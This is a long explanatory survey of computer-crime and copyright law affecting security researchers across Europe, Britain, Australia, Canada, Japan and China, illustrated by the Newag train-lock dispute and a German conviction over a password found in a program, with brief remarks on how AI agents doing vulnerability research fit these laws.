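A Polish dispute raises most of these questions. From 2021, Impuls trains built by the manufacturer Newag began failing after independent workshops had serviced them, according to Hackaday's *Polish Train Manufacturer Threatens Hackers Who Unbricked Their Trains* (2023). One of those workshops, SPS, overhauled trains for the regional railway in Lower Silesia, but the trains would not move once the work was finished. When SPS used a working Impuls to tow one of them, the working train stopped as well, according to RAILTARGET.

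Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system", but RAILTARGET says the 20,000 pages of technical documentation didn't mention one. SPS faced contractual penalties for every day of delay. An employee searched online for Polish hackers and found Dragon Sector, a group known for winning hacking contests, and SPS hired them.

The researchers extracted the software from the trains' control computers and reverse engineered it. In December 2023 they told a hacker congress that the software would lock a train under certain conditions. Some versions counted the days a train had stood still, and some compared its GPS position with the coordinates of workshops, including those of Newag's competitors. Others reacted to a replaced component or to a date. They also found an undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab that released the lock.

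Newag denies sabotaging its trains. It called the allegations slander and part of a smear campaign by competitors, and demanded on safety grounds that the repaired trains be taken out of service, according to The Tech Tribune's *Polish Hackers Fix Sabotaged Trains, Face Lawsuits from Railway Giant Newag*. It then sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw. Krechetov and Savenkova (2024), in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, report that it alleged defamation and gross copyright infringement.

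The copyright case opened on 28 August 2024, with Newag claiming almost six million zlotys (about €1.4 million). Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that the company acknowledged the researchers had not modified the trains' software. This weakens Newag's warning about safety and any claim that the researchers altered its code. The copyright claim could still rest on copying and decompiling the software.

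*Top System* should help the defendants considerably. The railway's trains would not run, which is a clear malfunction, and the EU judges had already accepted switching off a troublesome function as a correction. Newag could reply that a lock is a feature and not an error, but that argument would be awkward for a company that denies having built locks against its competitors. *Datel* also helps the researchers if they restarted trains only by pressing buttons or changing stored values.

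The conference talk is harder to defend, because the Court of Justice said the results of decompiling may be used only to correct the error. The researchers can answer that they described how the software behaved, which copyright doesn't protect, and didn't distribute Newag's code. If Newag complained about trade secrets, the researchers could also point to an exception in the 2016 directive for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

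No judgment in the copyright suit appears to have been published by early December 2026. Railway News' *Hacked Polish Trains* (2025), last updated in May 2026, still describes the affair as a legal dispute. The researchers have therefore been defendants for more than two years over a repair job that a workshop hired them to do.

### British law since Brexit

The United Kingdom implemented the Software Directive in its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 and has kept those provisions since leaving the EU. Section 50BA contains the right to observe, study and test a program. Section 50B permits decompilation for interoperability, and defines decompilation as converting a program from a low-level language into a higher-level one. Section 296A voids contract terms that restrict either right, or the right to make a necessary back-up. Section 50C permits copying or adapting a program to correct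 errors, unless the user's agreement prohibits it.

The British defence of fair dealing for research and private study does not cover decompiling a program. Section 29 of the Act excludes decompilation and refers to section 50B instead.

The most detailed British ruling on these sections is *IBM United Kingdom Limited v LzLabs GmbH & Ors*, a High Court judgment of March 2025. LzLabs made software that let companies run their old mainframe programs without an IBM mainframe. A related company, Winsopia, licensed IBM's software and studied it on LzLabs' behalf. In 2014 a Winsopia employee was investigating why a customer's program used so much processing power. He traced the problem to a small IBM routine, disassembled part of it and emailed about 35 annotated instructions to a Winsopia colleague, who forwarded them to LzLabs.

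Winsopia argued that its analysis of the routine was permitted study. The judge, Mrs Justice O'Farrell, held that Winsopia could have studied the routine's functioning by running the customer's program and examining the inputs and outputs. Instead, it had analysed each instruction to investigate how the routine produced its output, which she classed as IBM's protected expression. Winsopia's error-correction argument also failed, because the licence prohibited disassembly and Article 8 doesn't protect error correction from contrary contract terms. She found that, in any case, the real aim was to improve LzLabs' own product.

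LzLabs also relied on Article 6 to defend a tool that translated machine code into C one instruction at a time. Jones Day's *UK Court Rules on Reverse Engineering of Mainframe Software* (2025) explains that the judge rejected this defence because translating whole programs this way was not indispensable for interoperability. She ordered the losing defendants to pay £20 million towards IBM's costs before the court had assessed damages.

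Lord Justice Coulson refused permission to appeal in *LZLabs Gmbh & Ors v IBM UK Limited* (Court of Appeal, 2025), writing that observing, studying and testing a program is "entirely different" from disassembling, decompiling or reverse engineering it. On this view, a British researcher who decompiles a vendor's firmware in Ghidra can't rely on section 50BA, however good her motives.

The case may not apply broadly. IBM sued for breach of contract over a competing product, and Coulson said the dispute depended on its own facts. His reasons for refusing permission to appeal also carry less weight than a judgment after a full appeal. A court might be more sympathetic to someone who disassembled 35 instructions to confirm a vulnerability and told the vendor about it. But O'Farrell's distinction between what a program does and how it does it didn't depend on LzLabs being a competitor.

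Since Brexit, decisions the Court of Justice made before the end of 2020 still bind British courts by default, though the higher courts can now depart from them. *SAS* is one of these decisions, but *Top System* and *Datel* came later and are at most persuasive. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Bug off what if your software provider won't fix errors*, expected British courts to find *Top System* at least persuasive.

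In the LzLabs case it made no difference. The company complained that the judge had overlooked *Top System*, and Coulson answered that this ignored her finding about why the disassembly took place. He also agreed with her that *Datel* was not binding and didn't directly address the issues. The clearest divergence so far is therefore over error correction. An EU vendor can regulate error correction but not ban it, whereas a British vendor can apparently prevent it with an ordinary clause against disassembly.

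British law on software locks also goes further than the Directive by covering published information as well as tools. Section 296 of the Act applies to supplying tools whose sole intended purpose is to bypass a program's protection, and to publishing information intended to help people do so. In both cases the person must know, or have reason to believe, that someone will use the tool or information to make infringing copies. A blog post about a flaw in a router's login page should be safe, but a step-by-step guide to decrypting the firmware is riskier, especially if its author knows that people are using such guides to copy the software.

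## Do European and British criminal laws protect good-faith researchers?

A researcher who tests a flaw on a system someone else runs also has to consider criminal law, which varies more across Europe than the copyright rules do. Belgium and Portugal protect good-faith researchers by statute. Germany and the United Kingdom have promised to do so, but neither appears to have changed its law yet.

### What EU states have to punish

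Directive 2013/40/EU, on attacks against information systems, lists the computer crimes that nearly every EU member state must punish (Denmark opted out). Article 3 covers intentionally accessing a system "without right" by getting past a security measure. Other articles cover disrupting systems, tampering with data, intercepting private transmissions and supplying tools for these crimes. The maximum sentence must be at least two years in prison, or five for attacks on critical infrastructure, though states may leave minor cases unpunished.

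The preamble excludes people who act without criminal intent, such as a tester whom a company has hired or someone who doesn't know that she lacks permission. It also states that breaking a website's terms of service shouldn't be the sole basis for a prosecution, an issue that the US Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren*. Neither point helps a researcher who knows she has no permission but gets past a login page to warn the owner, because she intended the access even though her motive was good.

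States can still protect good-faith researchers. The directive's definition of "without right" refers to what national law permits as well as what the owner has authorised, so a statute can allow access that the owner never agreed to. The preamble encourages states to provide legal ways of finding and reporting security gaps, but does not require them to. The directive also sets only a minimum, so a state may punish more than it requires.

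### Permission by statute in Belgium and Portugal

Belgium introduced its protection in February 2023 and revised it in 2024. Anyone may look for flaws in a Belgian system without the owner's permission, provided they have no fraudulent intent or wish to cause harm. They may do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm and report a flaw. They must send a short notice to the organisation and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority, within 24 hours of discovering a potential flaw. A full report must follow within 72 hours of the discovery, and they may not publish anything without the Centre's consent. Testing the systems of courts, intelligence services and certain other public bodies requires a written agreement in advance.

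A researcher who meets these conditions doesn't commit the hacking and interception offences that the law lists. The protection doesn't cover copyright, so the limits on decompiling firmware still apply.

The Belgian deadlines suit a person who finds one flaw at a time. An AI agent might produce dozens of candidates overnight, many of them false, and the 24-hour deadline runs from the discovery of a *potential* flaw. It isn't clear how strong a suspicion has to be to trigger it. A cautious researcher would either report everything, which would overwhelm the Centre, or have the agent work no faster than she can check its output.

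Portugal added a similar exception to its cybercrime law in December 2025, in the decree that implemented NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive. The researcher must aim only to find flaws that she didn't create and to improve security by disclosing them. She must report at once to the system's owner, to whoever is responsible for any personal data involved, and to the national cybersecurity centre. The exception doesn't cover certain techniques, including denial-of-service attacks, phishing, password theft and malware. She must keep any data she obtains confidential and delete it within ten days of the fix.

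The researcher also may not seek any financial benefit beyond normal pay for her professional work. This condition is meant to exclude extortion, but it leaves unclear whether a hobbyist who collects an occasional bug bounty is protected. Another condition forbids unlawful processing of personal data, which is awkward because confirming that a database is exposed may involve looking at somebody's record.

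The Netherlands instead leaves it to prosecutors to decide whether to charge a researcher, as the US Justice Department's charging policy does. Since 2013, Dutch prosecutors' policy has been to ask whether the researcher served an important public interest, went no further than necessary and had no less intrusive way of showing the problem.

### A German conviction over a password in a program

Under section 202a of the German Criminal Code, anyone who overcomes special protection to gain unauthorised access to data not meant for them can be imprisoned for up to three years. Section 202b covers intercepting data in transit, and section 202c covers preparing either offence, for example by obtaining passwords or making hacking tools. None of these sections has an exception for research.

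Section 202a depends on whom the data is meant for, not on who owns the device. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the encrypted firmware in a router isn't meant for the buyer. Prosecutors seem unlikely to pursue her for examining her own router, but owning the device doesn't rule out liability as clearly as it does under American computer-crime law.

The Modern Solution case shows how quickly analysis of a local program can turn into a crime. Modern Solution, a company in Gelsenkirchen, makes software that connects retailers to online marketplaces. In 2021 a freelance programmer investigating a fault for one of these retailers found a database password inside the program. He used it to connect to Modern Solution's server and saw the data of about 700,000 shoppers, including customers of other retailers. He alerted the company, and a blogger working with him published an account of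 the flaw. Modern Solution filed a criminal complaint, and police searched the programmer's home.

The local court in Jülich at first refused to try him because it doubted that a password protected anything when the company had given its customers the software containing it. The regional court in Aachen overruled it, reasoning that a password still counts as protection if extracting it takes programming skill. In January 2024 the Jülich court fined him €3,000. The Aachen court dismissed his appeal later that year, and the higher regional court in Cologne upheld the conviction in 2025.

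Finding the password required only the customer's copy of the program, but he was convicted for using the password to reach data on the company's server. An AI agent that finds a password in a binary and tries it to check whether it works takes the same step.

The result might have been different in Belgium. The programmer could have argued that connecting once was necessary to confirm the flaw. But he would have had to notify the Centre within a day and get its consent before anything was published.

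In November 2024 Germany's justice ministry proposed that access should not count as unauthorised if the researcher intends to find a security gap and report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), and if the access is necessary to find the gap. The governing coalition collapsed that month, and the draft lapsed. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security research in its 2025 agreement, but no amendment appears to have become law.

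Another German proposal could discourage reporting. According to *Policy Pulse*, a July 2026 draft from the interior ministry would require the BSI to pass software flaws, including zero-days, to the foreign intelligence service, the BND. Researchers report to the BSI because its job is defence. If it has to share their findings with an agency that may want to exploit them, some researchers will probably report only to the vendor or not at all. The problem would be worse under a law like Belgium's, which protects researchers only if they report to the state.

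### Latvia's draft and the question of intent

On 29 July 2026, Latvia's Ministry of Defence opened a consultation on a safe harbour for research on essential and important services and critical infrastructure. Under the draft, researchers may access only the data they need to find a vulnerability, and their actions must be necessary to identify, verify and report it. Those actions must not disproportionately burden the system or endanger its security, data or continued operation.

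*Policy Pulse* objects that the operative text never mentions the researcher's intent, so she could take every reasonable precaution and still lose protection because a fragile server crashed. The newsletter proposes that the law require good intent and treat harmful effects as evidence against her that she can rebut. The ministry's stricter approach has some justification, since patients or passengers could suffer if a test disrupts a hospital or a railway. But an outside researcher often can't tell how fragile a system is. Under the ministry's explanatory notes, she should not act unless she is certain that the action is safe, and few people could be certain of that for any test on a live system.

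The notes also forbid using a vulnerability to measure its impact. They interpret compliant research as falling outside the existing crime of arbitrary access, but the draft doesn't amend the Criminal Law, and explanatory notes don't bind prosecutors or judges. On 29 June, Latvian police opened criminal proceedings against Elvis Strazdiņš, a security expert who had publicly analysed a breach at the state forestry company.

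Unlike many laws, the draft would require an organisation that receives a report to fix the flaw and notify the national authority. According to the notes, the organisation couldn't use the terms of its own disclosure programme to narrow researchers' rights.

| Country | Who is covered | Which acts | Must the owner agree? | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium (in force) | Anyone without fraudulent or harmful intent | What is necessary and proportionate to confirm and report a flaw | No, except for courts, intelligence services and some other public bodies | To the owner and the national centre: short notice within 24 hours, full report within 72 |
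| Portugal (in force) | Anyone seeking no gain beyond normal professional pay | What is strictly necessary to detect a flaw, without the banned techniques | No | Immediately, to the owner, anyone responsible for personal data and the national centre |
| Germany (current law) | No special protection for researchers | Only access that doesn't overcome protection, or that is authorised | Yes, to get past protection | None under sections 202a to 202c |
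| Latvia (2026 draft) | Anyone, whatever their intent | Necessary access to regulated systems that does not endanger them | No | Access must serve to identify, verify and report the flaw |

### Vendors have to take reports

Two EU laws make organisations deal with vulnerabilities, whoever finds them. One of them, NIS2 (2022), requires operators of important services such as energy, transport and health care to have procedures for handling and disclosing vulnerabilities. Each member state must also appoint a national response team to act as an intermediary between researchers and vendors, and researchers can ask to report anonymously.

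The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of products with digital elements, including routers and most commercial software. From December 2027, they must publish a coordinated disclosure policy, provide a contact address for reports and supply security updates throughout a product's support period.

The Act's reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. They apply when a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. The manufacturer must send an early warning to the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, and a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about it. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

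A researcher who finds the same flaw and reports it privately doesn't trigger these deadlines, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. Its preamble also excludes discoveries from good-faith testing. She can still report the flaw voluntarily to the authorities, who must then tell the manufacturer. This may help her if the manufacturer ignores her emails.

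Neither NIS2 nor the Cyber Resilience Act protects researchers from prosecution. Both regulate operators and manufacturers, while national law determines when a researcher's access is a crime. The preamble to NIS2 acknowledges that researchers may face criminal and civil liability in some countries, and encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting them. The Cyber Resilience Act's provision on voluntary reports expressly allows authorities to investigate and prosecute crimes. A company can therefore accept a report, fix the flaw as the law requires and still file a complaint about how the researcher found it.

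### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

The United Kingdom is no longer bound by EU law on this subject, and its own offence is broader than the directive requires. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The offence does not require breaking a security measure. Access is unauthorised if the person neither controls access to the material nor has the consent of someone who does. The maximum sentence is two years, or ten years for acts that impair a computer, even through recklessness.

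A researcher who attacks her own router should be safe from section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, because she controls access to it. If she attacks the manufacturer's server the same way, good faith is no defence. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated through a tsunami appeal website and then suspected it was fake. He altered the web address to test the site's security but did not gain access. The judge fined him £400 and expressed regret at having to convict him.

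Prosecutions like this are rare, but an investigation can do harm even if it doesn't lead to one. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* describes how police came to the home of Simon Whittaker, a consultant in Belfast, after his research was wrongly linked to the 2017 WannaCry attack. Another researcher, whose company works with the police, told a senior officer about having entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer replied that prosecutors would consider the public interest. A company can't easily buy insurance or instruct its staff based on such an assurance.

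### The promised British defence

Campaigners have asked for a change in the law since January 2020, and ministers long resisted. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected proposed amendments, saying criminals could exploit them as a loophole.

The government's position shifted on 3 December 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, spoke of creating a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities. Journalists reported this as a pledge to legislate. The CyberUp Campaign, an industry group that has led calls for reform, said more cautiously that the government was "looking at" a legal change.

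Over the following months, members of both houses tried to attach the reform to other bills. In February 2026, MPs withdrew two proposals for a formal review of the Act after ministers gave them assurances (CyberUp Campaign, *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*). In a written answer that month, Jarvis said that any change must not undermine action against cyber criminals (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, a peer raised the same worry in the Lords, warning against letting people with "malevolent intent" escape conviction (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

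In May, the government announced in the King's Speech, which sets out its programme for a session of Parliament, that a National Security Bill would reform the Act. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* reported that the government had not published a draft and expected to introduce the bill later in the year. The package would also create Cyber Crime Risk Orders, which would let authorities restrict people they consider an ongoing cyber threat.

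A week later, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described the planned defence, based on accounts from unnamed people whom officials had briefed. The defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to carry out the tests in person and stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. Only British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. Officials reportedly put their number at around 300, or about 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 people in the sector.

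If the account is accurate, the defence would be of little use for vulnerability research. Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already scan the whole internet continuously from outside Britain. A scan may show that a server runs an outdated program, but not that an attacker can get in, and owners routinely ask for proof before they act. Belgium lets a researcher take the steps needed to confirm the flaw, whereas the British plan would withdraw protection once the researcher began them.

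Accreditation would exclude most academics, hobbyists and bug hunters. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, said such rules would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Officials fear that a broad defence would give malicious hackers legal cover, which is an argument for vetting people before they probe strangers' systems. Belgium addresses the same fear through conditions on conduct. A criminal who had stolen data or ignored the reporting deadline would fail those conditions, whatever he claimed.

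The industry overstates its case when it lists Germany among the countries with less restrictive laws, given the Modern Solution conviction. Its inclusion of Belgium is better supported.

A Home Office spokesperson replied that the bill would "balance supporting legitimate research with protecting national security", and that the department would keep working with the industry while refining the proposal. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the reported conditions, so they may have changed since.

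The bill doesn't appear to have been published by early December 2026. In late July, the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still called it "forthcoming". The bill is easily confused with the National Security (State Threats) Bill, which the government introduced on 9 June and which has since become law. The Home Office's *New powers to crack down on hostile foreign state organisations* (2026) explains that this law targets groups that act for hostile foreign states.

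Some peers have meanwhile kept pursuing reform through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly regulates operators of essential services. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a clause from Lord Clement-Jones that would require ministers to review, within 12 months, whether a defence to section 1 is needed. The clause would produce only a report, not the defence itself. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the bill was still before Parliament on 16 November, with a major vote due eight days later.

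### Would an AI agent's work qualify?

The plans reported in May didn't address AI agents, according to The Record. Its sources read the rule on testing in person as preventing an accredited professional from directing others, which would disrupt the usual practice of senior staff supervising junior colleagues or automated tools. The rule can't sensibly exclude all automation, because scanning the internet requires automated tools. It is less clear how the rule would apply to an agent that chooses its own targets and decides what to try next. A court could treat the agent as the accredited person's tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping agent, or conclude that the person had delegated the test to it.

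Rapid7, a company that sells security tools, argues in Computer Weekly that defenders need to run automated scanning and AI-driven testing "at machine speed", and that only a public-interest defence would give them enough certainty to do so. The company would profit from such a defence, but the reported British defence's requirement to stop would cause problems even for a cautious user. SLYP, the bug-finding agent for Windows, accepts a flaw as real only after it causes a crash. An agent built that way would lose the defence as soon as it tried to confirm a suspected flaw, unless its operator had programmed it to stop at the first suspicion.

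## How do China, Japan, Australia and Canada treat the same work?

Australia and Canada have copyright exceptions written for security testing, which the EU and Britain lack. Japan relies on a broader rule that permits any use of a work for purposes other than enjoying it. China is fairly permissive about reverse engineering software, but it controls what people do with the flaws they find.

All four countries restrict breaking software locks, partly because of the 1996 Copyright Treaty of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Article 11 requires members to provide adequate protection and effective remedies against circumventing the technical measures that authors use to protect their works. This duty covers only measures that restrict acts the author hasn't authorised and the law doesn't permit. A country that lets researchers copy firmware to test it can therefore argue that the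 treaty doesn't require it to punish them for decrypting the firmware first. The treaty doesn't mention security research, so each country writes its own exceptions.

Trade agreements often require more than the treaty does. The Queensland Law Handbook (2026) traces Australia's current rules on digital locks to its free trade agreement with the United States, which helps explain why they closely resemble section 1201.

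### Australia's exception for security testing

Australia added section 47F to its Copyright Act in 1999 to allow decompilation for security testing. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Exceptions for computer programs* (2013) quotes the government's reason, which was to limit the damage that hackers and viruses could do to businesses and the public.

Under the section, which the legal database AustLII publishes in full, the owner or licensee of a copy of a program, or someone acting on their behalf, may reproduce or adapt it to test its security in good faith, or to investigate or correct a flaw. They may do the same for a system or network that includes the program. The researcher may copy only as much as is reasonably necessary, the information she wants must not be readily available elsewhere, and she can't start from a pirated copy.

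This suits the researcher with the router much better than European law does. She can decompile the firmware without asking the manufacturer, and she doesn't need to suspect a particular flaw first, because testing is itself a permitted purpose. The condition about available information could be a problem for patch diffing if the vendor has already published a full description of the flaw, but vendors rarely do.

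Under section 47H, any agreement that excludes or limits this exception has no effect, so a licence clause against reverse engineering can't stop her from decompiling the firmware to test it. ALRC's *Current law* notes that Australian copyright law generally lets contracts override its exceptions, except in the area of computer programs.

Section 47G is a greater risk. Under the 1999 amending Act, on WIPO's database of national laws, the exception "is taken never to have applied" if anyone uses or supplies the copy, or information derived from it, for another purpose without the copyright owner's consent. Selling a zero-day to a broker would therefore retroactively turn lawful decompilation into infringement. A conference talk is harder to classify. The researcher could argue that publishing the flaw helps to get it corrected. The manufacturer could reply that section 47F covers only flaws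 in "the original copy", meaning the researcher's own, and that a talk does nothing to correct that copy.

Courts have given little guidance. According to IPwars' *Use of Software and those computer defences again*, an appeal court held that a trial judge was wrong to think section 47F would protect a betting agency that had copied software to a contractor's servers for disaster recovery. The agency won anyway because its licence allowed the copy. Nobody in that case was looking for security flaws, so the ruling does little to clarify the law on bug hunting.

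Breaking a lock requires a second exception, which AustLII also publishes. The researcher must act solely to test, investigate or correct the security of a computer, system or network, and must have its owner's permission. As under section 1201(j), she can presumably give that permission herself for a router she owns. The act that breaking the lock enables must not infringe copyright in the program, so she still needs section 47F to cover the copying. If section 47G cancels that protection, she could also lose the right to break the lock. She bears the burden of proving the exception.

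The *Copyright Act 1968* (AustLII, 1968) also makes circumvention for commercial advantage or profit a crime, with a similar exception for security testing. A bug bounty hunter would want to be sure of meeting the exception's conditions.

### Canada's duty to warn the vendor

Canada's *Copyright Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985) has separate exceptions for security work and encryption research, both added in 2012. Section 30.63 allows a person to reproduce a work for the sole purpose of assessing the vulnerability of a computer, system or network, or correcting its security flaws, if the owner or administrator of that computer, system or network consents. As in the Australian rule on locks, the owner of a router can presumably consent to her own test.

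The section mentions reproducing a program but not translating or adapting it, which could raise doubt about whether it covers decompilation. The doubt is probably small, because a neighbouring section on compatibility describes translation into another computer language as a way of reproducing a program. A Canadian researcher could also rely on fair dealing, which covers research and which the Supreme Court of Canada has interpreted generously.

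Canada differs most from the other countries in what it requires before publication. A researcher who intends to publish a flaw in a program must first give the copyright owner adequate notice of the flaw and of her intention. She can skip the notice if the public interest in publishing without it outweighs the owner's interest in receiving it. This exception could apply if criminals were already using the flaw and the vendor had ignored earlier reports. The Act doesn't define "adequate", so she can't tell from the text whether 30 days is enough or she needs to wait 90, a common deadline in coordinated disclosure.

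The encryption exception, section 30.62, has the same rule on publication. It applies only if the research would be impractical without a copy, and the researcher must have obtained the work lawfully and informed the copyright owner. Unlike the American exception for encryption research, it doesn't require the researcher to seek permission.

Canada's *Bill C-11* introduced the ban on breaking digital locks, and matching exceptions apply to it. Section 41.15 again requires the consent of the computer's owner or administrator. It also covers some tools and services for the same work, which the temporary American exemption does not. But a researcher loses the protection if she infringes copyright or breaks any federal or provincial statute, however minor. The United States dropped a similar condition in 2021.

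The Canadian exceptions don't override licence terms. They include nothing like Australia's section 47H, so a vendor can probably enforce a clause against reverse engineering.

In November 2024 Canada added two more exceptions for breaking digital locks. Bill C-244 allows it for the sole purpose of maintaining or repairing a product, including related diagnosis, as Mondaq's *Unlocked circumvention of technological protection measures through repair exception* explains. *Bill C-294* (House of Commons of Canada, 2023) extends the interoperability exception to devices with embedded programs. A mechanic could use the repair exception to find out why a machine has stopped, but someone searching a working machine for unknown flaws would have more difficulty calling that diagnosis.

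### Japan and the enjoyment test

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, permits any necessary use of a work if the purpose isn't to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it, or to let someone else enjoy them. The use must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The article lists data analysis as one example of a permitted use, but doesn't mention security.

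The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which administers the Act, explained in 2019 guidance how enjoyment applies to software such as router firmware. A person enjoys a novel by reading it, but enjoys a program by running it and benefiting from what it does. Reading a program's code to learn how it works is therefore not enjoyment, so the agency treats reverse engineering for investigation and analysis as a permitted use.

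On this reading, a researcher may decompile the whole program, even if she doesn't already suspect a flaw, and may have an AI agent do the analysis. The exception doesn't apply if enjoyment is one of her purposes, for example if she rebuilds a game from its binary to play it on another machine. The guidance doesn't bind courts, and no court appears to have tested it in a bug-hunting case.

Japan's ban on bypassing access controls has exceptions for legitimate research on the controls and for acts that don't unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The second exception should help a researcher who decrypts firmware, studies it privately and distributes no copies. Article 30-4 doesn't void contrary contract terms, so a licence can probably forbid the analysis unless competition law or public policy makes the clause invalid.

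The permission to analyse a program doesn't extend to live systems. In 2005 a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a university researcher who had used a flaw in a website to extract personal data and had shown the method at a security event.

Japan also has an official channel for reporting flaws, run by the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government body. IPA's *情報システム等の脆弱性情報の取扱いに関する研究会* (2026), a report from its study group on vulnerability handling, counts 19,859 reports about software products and web applications between July 2004 and the end of 2025.

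### China's rules on reporting and publishing flaws

Chinese law treats reverse engineering as a defence to a trade secret claim. Under a 2020 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, a person who obtains a product through public channels may work out its technical information by dismantling, measuring or analysing it. The defence fails if the person first acquired the secret improperly and then claimed to have reverse engineered it.

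Copyright law is less explicit about decompilation. Software regulations let people study a program's design ideas and principles by installing, displaying, transmitting or storing it "and so on", which may or may not include decompiling it. Article 50 of the Copyright Law explicitly lets people break digital locks to test the security of computers and networks, or for research on encryption or software reverse engineering, as long as they don't give others the means to do so or infringe the owner's other rights.

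The stricter controls come from a regulation on flaws in network products, both hardware and software. Three agencies issued it in July 2021, and it took effect that September. According to the law firm Garrigues, it sets different duties for vendors, network operators and people who look for or publish flaws. Vendors must verify a flaw when they learn of it, report it to the industry ministry within two days and arrange a fix.

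Article 6 of China's vulnerability disclosure rules, as quoted by HackerOne, only "encourages" people to report flaws to the vendor. Many accounts describe a wider duty. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021), for example, reports that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government. Article 4 is also narrower than some accounts suggest. The translation in The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government* has the word "illegally" before "collect", so the article prohibits only what other rules already make illegal. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* describes it as a ban on collecting, selling or publishing information about flaws, which would outlaw nearly all security research.

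The rules still restrict what an independent researcher may publish or share. She may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, unless she has consulted the vendor and reported to the authorities, and she may not publish tools made to endanger networks by exploiting flaws. She also may not give unpublished details of a flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the vendor. A researcher in Shanghai can therefore warn an American router company, but can't send her unpublished notes to a colleague at an American university. Uploading them to a foreign AI service might break the same rule.

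Her warning will probably reach the Chinese government anyway, because a vendor covered by the rules has to report the flaw within two days of learning about it, usually before a fix is ready. Officials also expect large companies to report flaws in products they didn't make. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program, to the American foundation that maintains the program. The next month, Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly.

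### Do the reports reach Chinese state hackers?

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that China's industry ministry shares the vulnerability reports with other bodies, including ones tied to the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. Cary told The Record that this was like making American companies report flaws to the US civilian cyber agency and then having the CIA and NSA join it in running the database.

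Other sources infer that the state uses the vulnerabilities it receives. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) cites a Microsoft report as showing that fears of stockpiling "have likely been realised". Microsoft had observed Chinese groups using more zero-days in the first full year of the rules, but that increase could have other causes. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the risks of trade with China, states as fact in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government.

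Leaked documents support a related claim about hacking contests. Insurance Journal (2025) describes chats between employees of i-Soon, a Chinese security firm, about a request to the police ministry for zero-days from one contest, the Tianfu Cup. Because these flaws came from a contest, the chats don't show what happens to reports vendors make under the 2021 rules.

There is therefore good evidence that intelligence agencies can see the reports, but only circumstantial evidence that they use them in attacks. No public source appears to trace a particular flaw from the ministry's database to an attack. The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance, because an agency that used the reports this way would have strong reasons to hide it.

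China says it aims to standardise how people find, report, fix and publish flaws, and to prevent security risks. Its government routinely denies hacking other countries and accuses the United States of doing so. American agencies also seek zero-days, as *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes, but US law has no general requirement for vendors to report every flaw to the government before fixing it.

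The rules seem not to have changed in 2025 or 2026. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, lists them as current law (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, and in April regulators added security labels for networked products, for which manufacturers must run security tests and obtain assessment reports (MLex, *China introduces cybersecurity labeling rules for networked products*, 2026). Neither change appears to have replaced the two-day deadline.

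### The UN cybercrime treaty

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, could eventually influence computer-crime law in all these countries. Australia and Canada have signed it, but the United States hasn't. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories on 4 December 2026, but only three of the 40 ratifications the treaty needs to take effect.

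Article 7 requires states to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". A state may limit the crime to people who get past a security measure or have a dishonest or criminal intent, but it doesn't have to. The full text, in Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), mentions researchers in two places:

- **Tools.** Article 11 excludes people who make or possess hacking tools for purposes other than crime, such as authorised testing. It doesn't protect a researcher who tests someone else's system without authorisation.
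- **Recognition.** Article 53 lists recognising the contributions of security researchers among the measures that states *may* take to prevent cybercrime. Their work must be intended solely to improve security and must comply with national law.

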